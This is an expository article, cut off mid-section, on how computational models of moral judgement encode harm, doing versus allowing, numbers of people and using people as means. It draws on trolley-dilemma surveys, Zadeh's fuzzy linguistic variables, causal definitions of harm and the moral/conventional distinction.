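# How computational models of moral judgement represent harm, agency, numbers and the use of people as means

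## The four variables and what a linguistic variable is

A computational model of moral judgement is a program, or a set of equations, that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict on what someone in it did or might do. Psychologists build these models to explain how people judge, and engineers build them so that a machine can rule out some of its own options. In both cases, the model receives the situation only as a handful of variables, which are features with values, such as how many people die or whether the agent (the person whose act is being judged) caused the deaths.

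Two dilemmas about a runaway trolley have become the standard test of which variables a model needs. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a large man, and can save the five only by pushing him onto the track. His body will stop the trolley, and he will die. The philosopher Philippa Foot began the discussion in a 1967 paper, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge case.

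People judge the two cases differently, even though in both, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die otherwise. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put both cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged across countries, 81% said the bystander should divert the trolley and 51% said he should push the man. A model whose only input was the death toll could not reproduce this difference, because it would have to treat the two cases alike.

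About half the respondents were ready to push, so the common description of the two verdicts as opposites is an overstatement. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the respondents were volunteers and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The direction of the gap is more reliable. All 42 countries showed more support for diverting than for pushing, and *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* cites a similar study of 45 countries with broadly the same result.

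So a model needs more inputs than the toll, and four variables turn up again and again. One is whether a harm is a moral matter at all. Losing a fair chess match hurts, and so does breaking an ankle on ice, but few people would call either a wrong, and something in the model has to mark off the harms that bear on a moral verdict. Another is whether the agent does the harm or lets it happen, as a bystander does who leaves the trolley alone. Models also need the number of people affected on each side of the choice. Finally, they need to register whether the plan uses someone as a means. Pushing the man works only because the trolley hits him, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five just as well if the side track were empty. (The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as means.)

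Here is how the two cases come out, on the usual reading of each, if the bystander acts:

| Variable | Switch | Footbridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the harm a moral matter? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the agent do the harm? | Yes | Yes |
| How many die, and how many live? | 1 dies, 5 live | 1 dies, 5 live |
| Does the plan use someone as a means? | No | Yes |

Only the last row differs, but the pair doesn't quite isolate the effect of using people as means. As Awad and colleagues point out, the footbridge case also requires personal force against the victim, which the switch case does not, so the thirty-point gap alone cannot show how much each difference contributes.

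### Forms a variable can take

A model could store the number of people who die as a yes or no (does anyone die?), as a count, as a graded score for how grave the loss is, or as a word such as "few" or "many". A yes-or-no variable cannot separate one death from five, and that difference is the reason for diverting the trolley. A count preserves the difference, but a rule like "avoid acts that kill many people" cannot use a count until someone decides which counts are "many". If the cutoff is six, the rule treats six deaths the same as six hundred but does not apply to five.

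Variables with exact values, such as a yes or a count, are crisp variables. A cutoff of this kind defines a crisp set, which each number is either in or out of. In *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed an alternative, the fuzzy set, to which things belong to a degree between 0 and 1. A membership function gives each thing its degree. His example was the class of numbers "much greater than 1", in which he gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1. He called such a characterization "precise, albeit subjective".

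### Zadeh's definition of a linguistic variable

Ten years later, in *The concept of a linguistic variable and its application to approximate reasoning* (1975), Zadeh used fuzzy sets to make words usable in calculations. Seising (2011), in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages*, quotes Zadeh's complaint in the article that computers had done little for systems "strongly influenced by human judgement, perception or emotions", which for Zadeh included legal systems and the thought processes of a single person. Although Zadeh had human judgement in mind from the start, engineers were the first to take up the idea, beginning with the control of a small steam engine.

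A linguistic variable is a variable whose values are words, each with a fuzzy set for its meaning. The formal definition has five parts. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, give a version that closely follows Zadeh's, and for the death toll it might run:

- a name: "number of deaths";
- a set of terms: "few", "many", "not many", "very many" and so on;
- an underlying scale, or universe of discourse: the whole numbers from one upwards;
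- a rule for forming terms, or grammar: start with "few" or "many", and put "not" or "very" in front if desired;
- a rule for the meaning of terms, which assigns each of them a fuzzy set on the scale.

The grammar matters because it produces many terms from a few words. Bodenhofer and Bauer begin with three adjectives ("small", "medium", "large") and two adverbs ("at least", "at most"), which yield nine terms. Allowing "and" and "or" between those nine, and adding the terms "empty" and "anything", brings the total to 173. Drawing a curve by hand for each would be tedious, so the last rule normally computes the meaning of a compound term from the meanings of its parts.

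Nothing in the definition stops a designer from giving the words silly meanings. "Few" could have its peak at a higher number than "many". Bodenhofer and Bauer regard this as a serious threat, because the attraction of a fuzzy system is that a person can read its rules and understand what it will do; without that, they argue, it is one more black box. For the vocabulary of 173 terms they prove that the meanings respect the expected relations between the words exactly when three conditions hold. The fuzzy sets for "small", "medium" and "large" must come in that order on the scale, none of them may dip and rise again, and at every point the three degrees must add up to 1. (The proof assumes that each adjective fits some point on the scale completely.)

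The same worry applies to a moral rule base, the set of if-then rules that turns the input variables into a verdict. Someone who checks the rule "if many people die, the act is very wrong" will apply their own sense of "many".

### A membership function with numbers

Suppose that the degree to which a death toll is "many" rises in a straight line, from 0 at one death to 1 at eleven deaths, and stays at 1 after that. For a toll of *n* between one and eleven, the membership function is

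degree of "many" = (*n* − 1) / 10.

Two deaths are then "many" to degree 0.1, six deaths to degree 0.5, and eleven or more to degree 1. If "few" is the opposite of "many", its degree is 1 minus the degree of "many", so the five people in the trolley's path are "many" to degree 0.4 and "few" to degree 0.6. One option for "very many" is to square the degree of "many", which Zadeh (1977), in *Theory of Fuzzy Sets*, calls concentration. Six deaths are then "very many" only to degree 0.25, while eleven are still "very many" to degree 1.

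The designer decides where the line starts and stops. Someone who plans for earthquakes might run it from one death to 101, and six deaths would then be "many" to degree 0.05. Zadeh accepted this, writing in 1977 that the meaning of a particular degree is "purely subjective". That may be harmless in a steam engine, where an engineer can adjust the curves until the engine runs well. In a moral model, the choice of curve is partly a moral choice, and there is no comparable test to show that a curve is wrong.

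In the example, 0.5 measures how well the word "many" fits six deaths. It is not a probability, because it is certain that six people died. An act with an even chance of killing one person or eleven has the same average toll, but there 0.5 is the probability of eleven deaths, which are "many" to degree 1. A model that confused the two meanings of 0.5 would treat six certain deaths and a gamble on eleven as the same input.

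The arithmetic differs as well. The probabilities of all the possible tolls must add up to 1, whereas the degrees to which one, two, three and so on up to eleven deaths are "many" add up to 5.5. And on the definitions in *Fuzzy Sets*, where "not" subtracts a degree from 1 and "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, six deaths are "many and not many" to degree 0.5. The probability that something both happens and does not happen is always 0. (Fuzzy logic has other versions of "and", and the one that Bodenhofer and Bauer use gives 0 here too, so this particular contrast depends on the choice.)

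Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature". Zadeh (1978) later illustrated the point in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* by comparing how easily a man called Hans could eat a given number of eggs for breakfast with how likely he is to do so. Three eggs get a degree of ease of 1 and a probability of 0.1.

This is the strict sense of "linguistic variable", used in fuzzy logic. In a looser sense, a linguistic variable is any feature described in words, such as "the injury was serious" or "the victim was a stranger", with no scale or curve behind it. (Sociolinguists use the phrase for a feature of speech that varies with a speaker's class or setting.) Models of moral judgement contain both strict and loose linguistic variables. If the variable is strict, a critic can look up what "serious" means in the model and object to that definition, whereas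 the meaning of a loose variable depends on the person or program reading the word.

These curves are precise, but they may not capture what speakers mean. Discussions with the linguist George Lakoff in the early 1970s shaped Zadeh's treatment of words like "very". Lakoff later concluded that fuzzy logic was the wrong logic for linguistics, and told Seising that "it doesn't work for real natural languages".

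### Predicting judgements and prescribing conduct

The same four variables can be used in both descriptive and prescriptive models. A descriptive model predicts what people will say about a case, and is tested against what they actually say. If half of a population would push the man, a good descriptive model of that population predicts about half. A prescriptive model sets out what an agent ought to do. No survey can show that it is right, because the share of people who support pushing the man doesn't measure how strong the moral case for pushing him is.

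A finding by Awad and colleagues illustrates the difference between descriptive and prescriptive models. They compared countries by relational mobility, or how easily people there can form new relationships, and found that acceptance of the sacrifice rose with it (the correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge). They suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices look less trustworthy to others, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace. Relational mobility is therefore a sensible input to a descriptive model. In a prescriptive model, it would make the rightness of killing one person to save five depend on how easy it is to make new friends, and probably no one would defend that.

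Some researchers draw moral conclusions from empirical findings. The best-known attempt is by the psychologist Joshua Greene. *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, by Gawronski, Ng and Dale, sets out his argument and its problems. Greene holds that judgements in favour of the sacrifice come from deliberately weighing costs and benefits, and judgements against it from an automatic emotional reaction to the idea of causing harm. That reaction responds to things like physical contact with the victim, which is morally irrelevant, so Greene concludes that judgements based on deliberate weighing are more reliable.

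Gawronski and colleagues dispute the psychology. If deliberate weighing produces the judgements in favour, time pressure or a distracting task should make them rarer. Some experiments found this, several found no effect, and a few found the opposite. If the psychological theory is in doubt, they say, so is the moral conclusion that rests on it. That seems right, but the moral argument would have a gap even if the psychology were perfect. It assumes that physical contact is morally irrelevant, which is a moral claim that experiments on how people judge don't establish. Engineers face the same gap when they fit a model to human verdicts and then use its predictions to guide a machine. They have moved from describing how people judge to prescribing what the machine should do, so they need some reason to think the verdicts are worth following.

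### The output variable

These models usually output permissibility, meaning whether, or how far, an act is morally allowed. Like the inputs, permissibility can be crisp or graded. A fuzzy model needs a last step, defuzzification, to turn its graded outputs into one number or one choice. Instead of asking people about permissibility, some researchers ask whether an act is wrong, while others ask whether it is acceptable or appropriate, what the agent should do, or what the participant would do. Many have treated the answers to these questions as interchangeable.

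Moral terms are not fully interchangeable, although the differences between them can be small. *It's not right but it's permitted* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2017) reviews the earlier evidence. O'Hara and colleagues (2010) gave participants 15 scenarios, varying the moral term at random, and found that the term had a statistically significant effect of 0.019, or roughly 2% of the variance. They concluded that wording does not undermine research on moral judgement. Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments found a more systematic difference. Answers about wrongness and permissibility went together, as did answers about blame and punishment, but participants weighed the agent's mental state and the resulting harm differently for the two pairs.

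Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal then ran their own study, with 660 participants. Each read about someone who could commit a fairly small transgression to prevent a larger harm, and rated the act on six seven-point scales: wrong, blameworthy, impermissible, unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. The last two drew harsher ratings than the other four. Ratings were harsher on every scale when the story mentioned a four-year jail sentence, and milder when it called the act legal. This effect of the law was almost twice as large for "impermissible" (0.031) as for any other term (0.018 at most). A model that outputs permissibility is therefore likely to reflect some of what people believe about the law, whether or not it has a variable for the law. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interaction between wording and law was no longer significant when the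 analysis grouped the answers by dilemma instead of by participant.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal attribute the harsh ratings for "should" to reputation, since people do not want to look cold. But the meanings of the words may be enough to explain the ratings. "Should" is a stronger claim than "permissible", since a person can think an act is allowed without thinking that anyone ought to do it. This explanation does not easily fit a 2015 result by Gold and colleagues, which Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also cite. In a trolley dilemma, more people said that one should divert the trolley than said that diverting it was permissible. Taken literally, this means that some people recommended an act they thought was forbidden. Perhaps they understood the question about permissibility as one about the rules.

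The question people were asked is part of the data a model has to fit. The figures of 81% and 51% come from asking "What should the man in blue do?" and offering two pictures to choose between. A model that fits them predicts choices under that question, but it might not predict how permissible the same people would rate each act. The 51% is a share of respondents, each of whom gave a plain yes or no, rather than a degree of permissibility in the fuzzy sense.

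## What counts as harm and when harm is a moral wrong

A falling branch might break a man's arm. So might a mugger who wants his wallet, a woman he is trying to strangle, or a surgeon he has asked to reset a bone that healed crooked. The injury is the same each time, but only the mugger wrongs him. A model of moral judgement therefore needs one variable for how much harm occurs and another for whether that harm is a moral wrong. The two are easy to merge into a single input called "harm", and even some careful definitions of harm partly do this.

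### Harm as a comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If *U* (for utility) stands for how well off a person is, then

harm = max(0, *U* without the event − *U* with the event).

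The "max" sets the harm to zero when the event leaves the person better off.

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, a man with two sound arms is at 0.9 and the same man with a broken arm is at 0.6. The mugger and the branch each harm him by 0.3. The surgeon's patient was at 0.7 with his crooked bone and will be at 0.85 once the arm has healed. The difference is negative, so the harm is 0, and on this account the surgeon injures him without harming him. The strangler also loses 0.3. The formula does not distinguish the mugger from the storm, or from the woman defending herself, because it measures only how much worse off someone ends up.

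Even as a measure of that, the formula has two well-known problems. One is preemption, where one cause brings about an outcome just before another would have. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the formula gives a harm of 0. In another of the paper's examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it, so by the formula the drone harmed nobody.

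The other problem is that the formula counts every failure to benefit someone as a harm. In one example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman has harmed him. Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and took such problems as a reason to drop it altogether.

### Repairing the definition with causal models

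Beckers and colleagues think the notion can be saved by being more careful about causes. They use causal models, which are sets of variables joined by equations, so that one can work out what would happen if one of the variables changed. For Batman, let *H* be 1 if he has a heart attack and *C* be 1 if the cannonball hits him. Three more variables follow from these:

- *S* = *H* (his heart stops if he has a heart attack);
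- *K* = *C* and not *S* (the cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is beating);
- *D* = *S* or *K* (he dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him).

In the story, *H* and *C* are both 1, so *S* is 1, *K* is 0 and *D* is 1. Changing *H* to 0 turns *K* into 1, and *D* stays at 1, which is why the simple comparison finds no harm. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, which comes from earlier work by Halpern, allows one further step. While changing *H*, one may hold other variables at the values they actually had. The cannonball in fact killed nobody, so *K* may stay at 0, and with *H* and *K* both at 0 Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death. (One may not hold a variable at a value it never had, which stops the test from making everything a cause of everything.)

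On their definition, an act harms someone if the outcome is worse for that person than some default level of utility, and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Under the first condition, Robin is not harmed in the golf clubs case if his default is to have no new clubs, because he has not fallen below it. The second condition deals with preemption.

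The default can change with the story. If Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought Robin clubs at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, so Batman harms Robin by keeping them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

A third condition separates harm from what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm. In their example, a self-driving car is eight seconds away from a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob gets hurt. His utility is 0.5, where it would have been 0 if the car had done nothing and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. If the default is 1, the car harmed him, by the same reasoning as in Batman's case, which here holds fixed that there was no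 collision with the stationary car. But strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have been even worse for the person, and doing nothing would have been worse for Bob. The manufacturer can therefore say that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him instead, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about which options belong in the model.

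The same team turned this into a graded measure. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the harm relative to an alternative is

max(0, min(default, *U* of the alternative outcome) − *U* of the actual outcome),

and the harm of the act is the largest value over all the alternatives. For Bob this gives min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. If Robin is at 0.5 without clubs, would be at 0.6 with them, and has a default of 0.5, it gives min(0.5, 0.6) − 0.5 = 0.

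### A default action instead of a default level

Richens and colleagues also use causal models, but their default is an action. They define the harm of an act as the amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken the default action, averaged over what might have happened. If the default is for Batman to keep his clubs and he keeps them, the two outcomes are identical and the harm is 0.

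Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die, so 20% die in all. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. They report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, even though the death rates are equal. Their measure of harm explains this preference when "no treatment" is the default action. Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. Half of the 20% whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived untreated, so its harm is 0.1.

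A machine that only maximises survival rates has no basis for choosing between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the utility, which is the harm multiplied by a number that sets how strongly the machine avoids harm. They tested this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A lower dose than the most effective one could reduce the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

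The two teams disagree about the numbers for the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 20% are all the patients whom Treatment 2 kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway, as with Batman's heart attack. The 16% appears to come from comparing the treatments with each other as well as with no treatment, since 20% of patients die after Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them. The 16% figure is hard to reconcile with ordinary speech. If a safe drug does nothing and the patient dies, most people would say that the disease killed him, not that the doctor also harmed him by withholding a riskier drug.

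But using a default action also has a problem. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the harm is 0. That can't be right, because the medicine made the patient much worse, even though the doctor did nothing wrong. A designer who chooses "what a good doctor would do" as the default is measuring something closer to fault than to harm.

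An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* compares two cases. In the first, Bob has two dollars, and Alice steals one, which stops Eve, a better thief, from stealing both. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. In both cases Bob gets the middle of three outcomes, Alice's act prevents the worst, and the equations are identical. Yet the common intuition is that Alice harms Bob by stealing the dollar but not by shooting him.

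No formula that depends only on the equations and the utilities can give both answers. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two measures of harm. They consider direct harm, which leaves out the effect that Alice's act has through Eve, relevant to the theft, and total harm, which includes that effect, relevant to the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who may choose which causal paths to count can tailor the result.

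The objection is fair, but the pair of cases suggests a simpler explanation. Alice shoots Bob for his sake but robs him for her own, and her reason bears on whether she wronged him. It need not also change how much harm he suffered. Choosing a default likewise involves a moral question. Beckers and colleagues ask whether Robin is entitled to expect golf clubs, and Richens and colleagues ask whether the giver has an ethical obligation. These definitions of harm are better than the simple comparison, but either one requires some moral judgements before a model applies its moral rules.

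### Moral matters and conventions

The word "moral" has two opposites, "immoral" and "non-moral", which the philosopher William Frankena distinguished, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The storm's damage is non-moral, because there is nobody to judge. Breaking the strangler's arm is a moral matter, since one can ask whether the woman used more force than she needed, but it is not immoral. A variable for whether a harm is a moral matter should only separate moral from non-moral harms, because whether the act is immoral is the judgement the model is meant to produce.

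The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the best-known test for whether people treat something as a moral matter. He was arguing against Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that young children see all rules alike. Turiel described a small offence to children, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and if they called it wrong, he asked further questions:

- Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if there were no rule against it?
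- Would it be wrong in another school, in another country or at another time?
- Why is it wrong?

Children judge moral offences to be wrong everywhere, even if a teacher permits them, and explain that they cause harm or injustice or violate someone's rights. They judge conventional offences to be wrong only where there is a rule against them, and give reasons to do with custom, order or authority. They also usually consider moral offences more serious. Most children draw the distinction by their fourth birthday, and researchers have found the same pattern in many countries and religions.

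Psychologists have challenged both parts of the rule that this suggests to a model builder. The rule would set a variable to "moral" if there is a victim and to "conventional" if there is not.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, attacked the half about victims. They noticed that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies came from the schoolyard, even in a study of psychopathic murderers in prison. So they put a wider range of acts on a website, where 1,635 adults took part. Each participant read two versions of one story. In most of the stories, a rule or an order forbade the act in one version and not in the other. After each version, participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. These are the percentages who said it was OK:

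| Act | No rule against it | A rule forbids it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physically abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

The two columns differ by 38 to 49 percentage points in the top three rows. They would be nearly equal if harm were enough to make people treat an act as wrong whatever the authorities permit. Other stories varied the time or place. Many participants said it was OK for an officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004. Slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome according to 11% of participants, and in the American South according to 7%. Kelly and colleagues also call this difference dramatic, but it is four percentage points, and about nine in ten participants rejected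 slavery in each setting.

The results are less damaging to Turiel than they look. In four of the six rows, most participants rejected the act even when no rule forbade it. In the top row, the harm is meant to prepare soldiers for capture, and someone who joins an elite unit has arguably accepted it. The teacher spanks a pupil who has been hitting other children. A participant who thought these purposes good enough would call the act OK until someone in charge forbade it, and would then object to the disobedience. Turiel had limited his clear cases to harm "in the absence of strong conflicting concerns", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. On this reading, the rule that harm alone makes an act wrong fails, and a model must also represent the harm's purpose and whether the person harmed consented.

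The order in which participants read the two versions affected their answers to most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret this. A later study by Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) also found results that didn't fit Turiel's pattern. Critics have challenged the methods of both studies, and the Encyclopedia treats the question as open.

### Harm as people perceive it

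Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, also put harm at the centre of moral judgement, but they mean something different by it. They begin with an example in which a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. The verb is made up, so readers have no idea what the man did, yet they at once think it was immoral. According to Schein and Gray, readers recognise a pattern in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. The theory is named after this pair, or dyad. People intuitively match acts against the pattern, and the better the match, the more harmful and immoral the act seems.

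Harm in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on who perceives it. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face but hardly condemn a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because a toddler has little capacity to plan and an ant has little capacity to suffer. A storm does no harm in this sense, since nobody intends it. Opponents of abortion see a vulnerable child, while defenders of abortion see cells that feel nothing, and their moral disagreement follows from this difference in perception.

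Schein and Gray call the pattern a "fuzzy cognitive template", and a designer could turn it into a linguistic variable in the strict sense, with a membership curve for each of its three parts, "intentional", "damaging" and "vulnerable". Suppose the blow to the two-year-old scores 1, 0.7 and 1 on these parts, and the squashed ant scores 0.1, 1 and 0.1. If "and" takes the smallest degree, as in Zadeh's original definitions, the blow is "harmful" to degree 0.7 and the squashing to degree 0.1. A falling branch that breaks a child's arm might score 0, 0.7 and 1, so it would be harmful to degree 0. A designer who took the average instead would give the branch 0.57, more than the 0.4 for the ant, even though no one intended the branch to fall.

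In the theory, people also see more harm in an act once they judge it immoral. For example, the cereal maker John Harvey Kellogg condemned masturbation and quoted the claim that neither plague nor war had produced results so disastrous. Schein and Gray use this mutual reinforcement between perceived harm and perceived immorality to explain how moral opinions harden. When modellers use people's ratings of how harmful an act is, those ratings may partly reflect how wrong people think it is.

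### Wrongs without harm

The other half of the simple rule was that offences without a victim are merely conventional. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues challenged this with a study of orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India. The participants thought it seriously wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken on the day after his father's death, and seemed to treat the offence as moral. Turiel and his colleagues answered that the participants did see a victim, because they believed the son's meal would deprive his father's soul of salvation.

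Jonathan Haidt then wrote stories in which it was hard to find a victim. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Haidt and his colleagues asked participants in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt, and whether the act would be wrong in a country where it was customary. Many participants, especially poorer ones, treated such acts as moral offences, and wealth made more difference than city. But Turiel's school rejects one of the signs Haidt used to identify a moral judgement, willingness to punish, because people also punish breaches of convention.

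Better-controlled studies have found evidence on both sides. Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) reused a story that another researcher had presented as disgusting but harmless, in which a dinner guest spits in his own glass before drinking from it. They found that 71% of participants thought the spitting negatively affected someone else at the table, and those participants were more likely to condemn it even if the host allowed it. In two studies by Berniūnas and colleagues (2016 and 2020), however, participants themselves said that acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag harmed nobody, but still judged many of them by Turiel's moral pattern.

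Schein and Gray deny that any wrong is intuitively harmless. They argue that people immediately see harm in supposedly harmless wrongs and need effort to talk themselves out of it, so questionnaires that give participants plenty of time miss the intuition. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because it is unclear what would count as evidence against it if a person's own statement that nobody got hurt does not. The theory also allows for condemnation to produce perceived harm, so finding that people see harm in an act they condemn doesn't show which came first.

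McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, reject the search for a single essence of immorality. They argue that people learn to class acts as wrong the same way they learn to class things as fruit, by repetition and in context. People learn that incest is wrong without much discussion, because the subject is taboo, so they never learn any reasons. This would explain why some people insist that an act is wrong but cannot say why, a reaction psychologists call moral dumbfounding. If McHugh and colleagues are right, a model that judges acts to be wrong only on the basis of harm will miss some judgements that people hold firmly.

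Other wrongs have nothing to do with taboo. If a man secretly reads a friend's diary and never tells anyone or acts on what he read, she may be no worse off. The counterfactual formula then gives a harm of 0, but most people would say he wronged her, because she has a right to privacy.

The right notion of harm depends on the model's purpose. A descriptive model should probably use harm as the population perceives it, including harm to souls if the population believes in them. A prescriptive model cannot do that, because it would then have to forbid masturbation whenever enough people believed, as Kellogg did, that it is harmful. It needs a measure of how much worse off someone really is, and a separate input for rights.

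### Encoding the variable

The simplest way to encode harm is a yes-or-no flag for "morally relevant harm". What the flag measures depends on how the annotator sets it. Suppose an annotator reads a hundred stories and marks "yes" for the muggings and "no" for the operations, the storms and the acts of self-defence. A model with the single rule "if the flag is yes, the act is wrong" will then agree with people almost perfectly, because it copies the annotator's moral verdicts. The designer might still report that harm predicts moral judgement with great accuracy, even though the flag recorded the annotator's moral judgement as well as harm.

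Frankena's distinction offers some protection. If the flag means "open to moral assessment", the annotator has to mark "yes" for self-defence and surgery, and the model needs other inputs to distinguish them from mugging. The model's accuracy will fall, but it will better reflect what the model can do.

A graded score, such as harm from 0 to 10, distinguishes a bruise from a death, but a more harmful act is not always more wrong. Donating a kidney harms the donor far more than a pickpocket harms a tourist. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, points out that an event can be bad without being morally wrong, as when someone breaks their own leg. He also found that in a large sample of American English, "bad" appears 216 times more often with a degree word ("how bad", "pretty bad") than without one. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio is between 0.2 and 1.5. People readily grade badness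 but tend to treat permission as a yes or a no. A model that derives permissibility from a harm score alone therefore needs a cutoff, and no cutoff on that score will allow the kidney donation and forbid the pickpocketing.

A harm score that comes from human ratings may also be circular, though less obviously than the flag. If Schein and Gray are right about the loop, raters who disapprove of an act will rate it as more harmful. Having different groups rate harm and wrongness removes some of the problem, but both groups are likely to disapprove of the same things.

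The remaining option is to give the model separate inputs for consent, desert (whether the person deserves what happens to them) and justification. The four broken arms then look like this:

| Case | Injury | Who caused it | Consent | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm | Broken arm | Nobody | – | – |
| Mugging | Broken arm | Mugger | No | To take a wallet |
| Self-defence | Broken arm | Woman under attack | No | To stop a strangling |
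| Surgery | Broken arm | Surgeon | Yes | To straighten the bone |

No two rows are alike, and every entry is something that a witness could confirm without a view on whether the act was wrong. (Descriptions often leave out one of these facts, so the model also needs default rules for excuses.)

Separate inputs can still include the verdict. The last column gives a purpose, and an annotator who writes "justified" there has made the judgement that the model is supposed to make. In Malle's example, a father hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. The spines and the danger of infection are facts, and the model should compare the pain with the infection to conclude that the pain is justified. A flag for "self-defence" has the same weakness, because an annotator would set it to "yes" both for a woman who breaks a strangler's arm and for one who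 shoots a man for slapping her.

Desert is harder to reduce to facts. Whether a prisoner deserves his sentence depends on whether his earlier act was wrong, so the model must either judge that act first or use an outside judgement, such as a court's.

Consent seems the most factual of the three, and a model can often record it as yes or no. Some designers will want degrees of consent, because a person can agree at gunpoint, or agree to an operation on the left arm and have one on the right. They then have to define what a value of 0.5 means. It might mean that the patient agreed under some pressure, that she agreed to only part of the operation, or that the hospital has lost the form and nobody knows whether she agreed. The last is a probability, and the hospital could resolve it by finding the form or asking the patient. In the other two cases, more information would not turn partial consent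 into full consent.

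## Doing harm versus letting harm happen

Suppose a passer-by hears the branch crack above the man and could spare him by shouting a warning, but walks on without a word. The man breaks his arm, just as the mugger's victim did. Yet most people would say that the mugger did the harm, while the passer-by only let it happen.

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard (2012) describes a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way she sees a third man, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops for Charlie, the other two will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. In another version, the boulder blocks the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards Charlie. That does not seem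 permissible, even though one man dies and two live in both versions.

Woollard thinks that giving up the doctrine of doing and allowing would have drastic results. Philippa Foot pointed out that nobody thinks keeping the price of a winter coat instead of giving it to Oxfam is as bad as murdering someone for the same sum. If doing and allowing harm were morally equal, either the murder would be much less serious than people believe or keeping the money would be much worse.

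### Five definitions and a ventilator

A model that distinguishes doing harm from letting it happen needs a definition of the distinction, and philosophers have offered several. These definitions lead to different classifications of a pair of cases that the philosopher Jeff McMahan devised. In one, a doctor acting with official approval switches off the ventilator keeping a patient alive, and the patient dies. In the other, the patient's enemy sneaks into the hospital and switches it off, with the same result. McMahan holds that the doctor allows the patient to die, while the intruder kills him.

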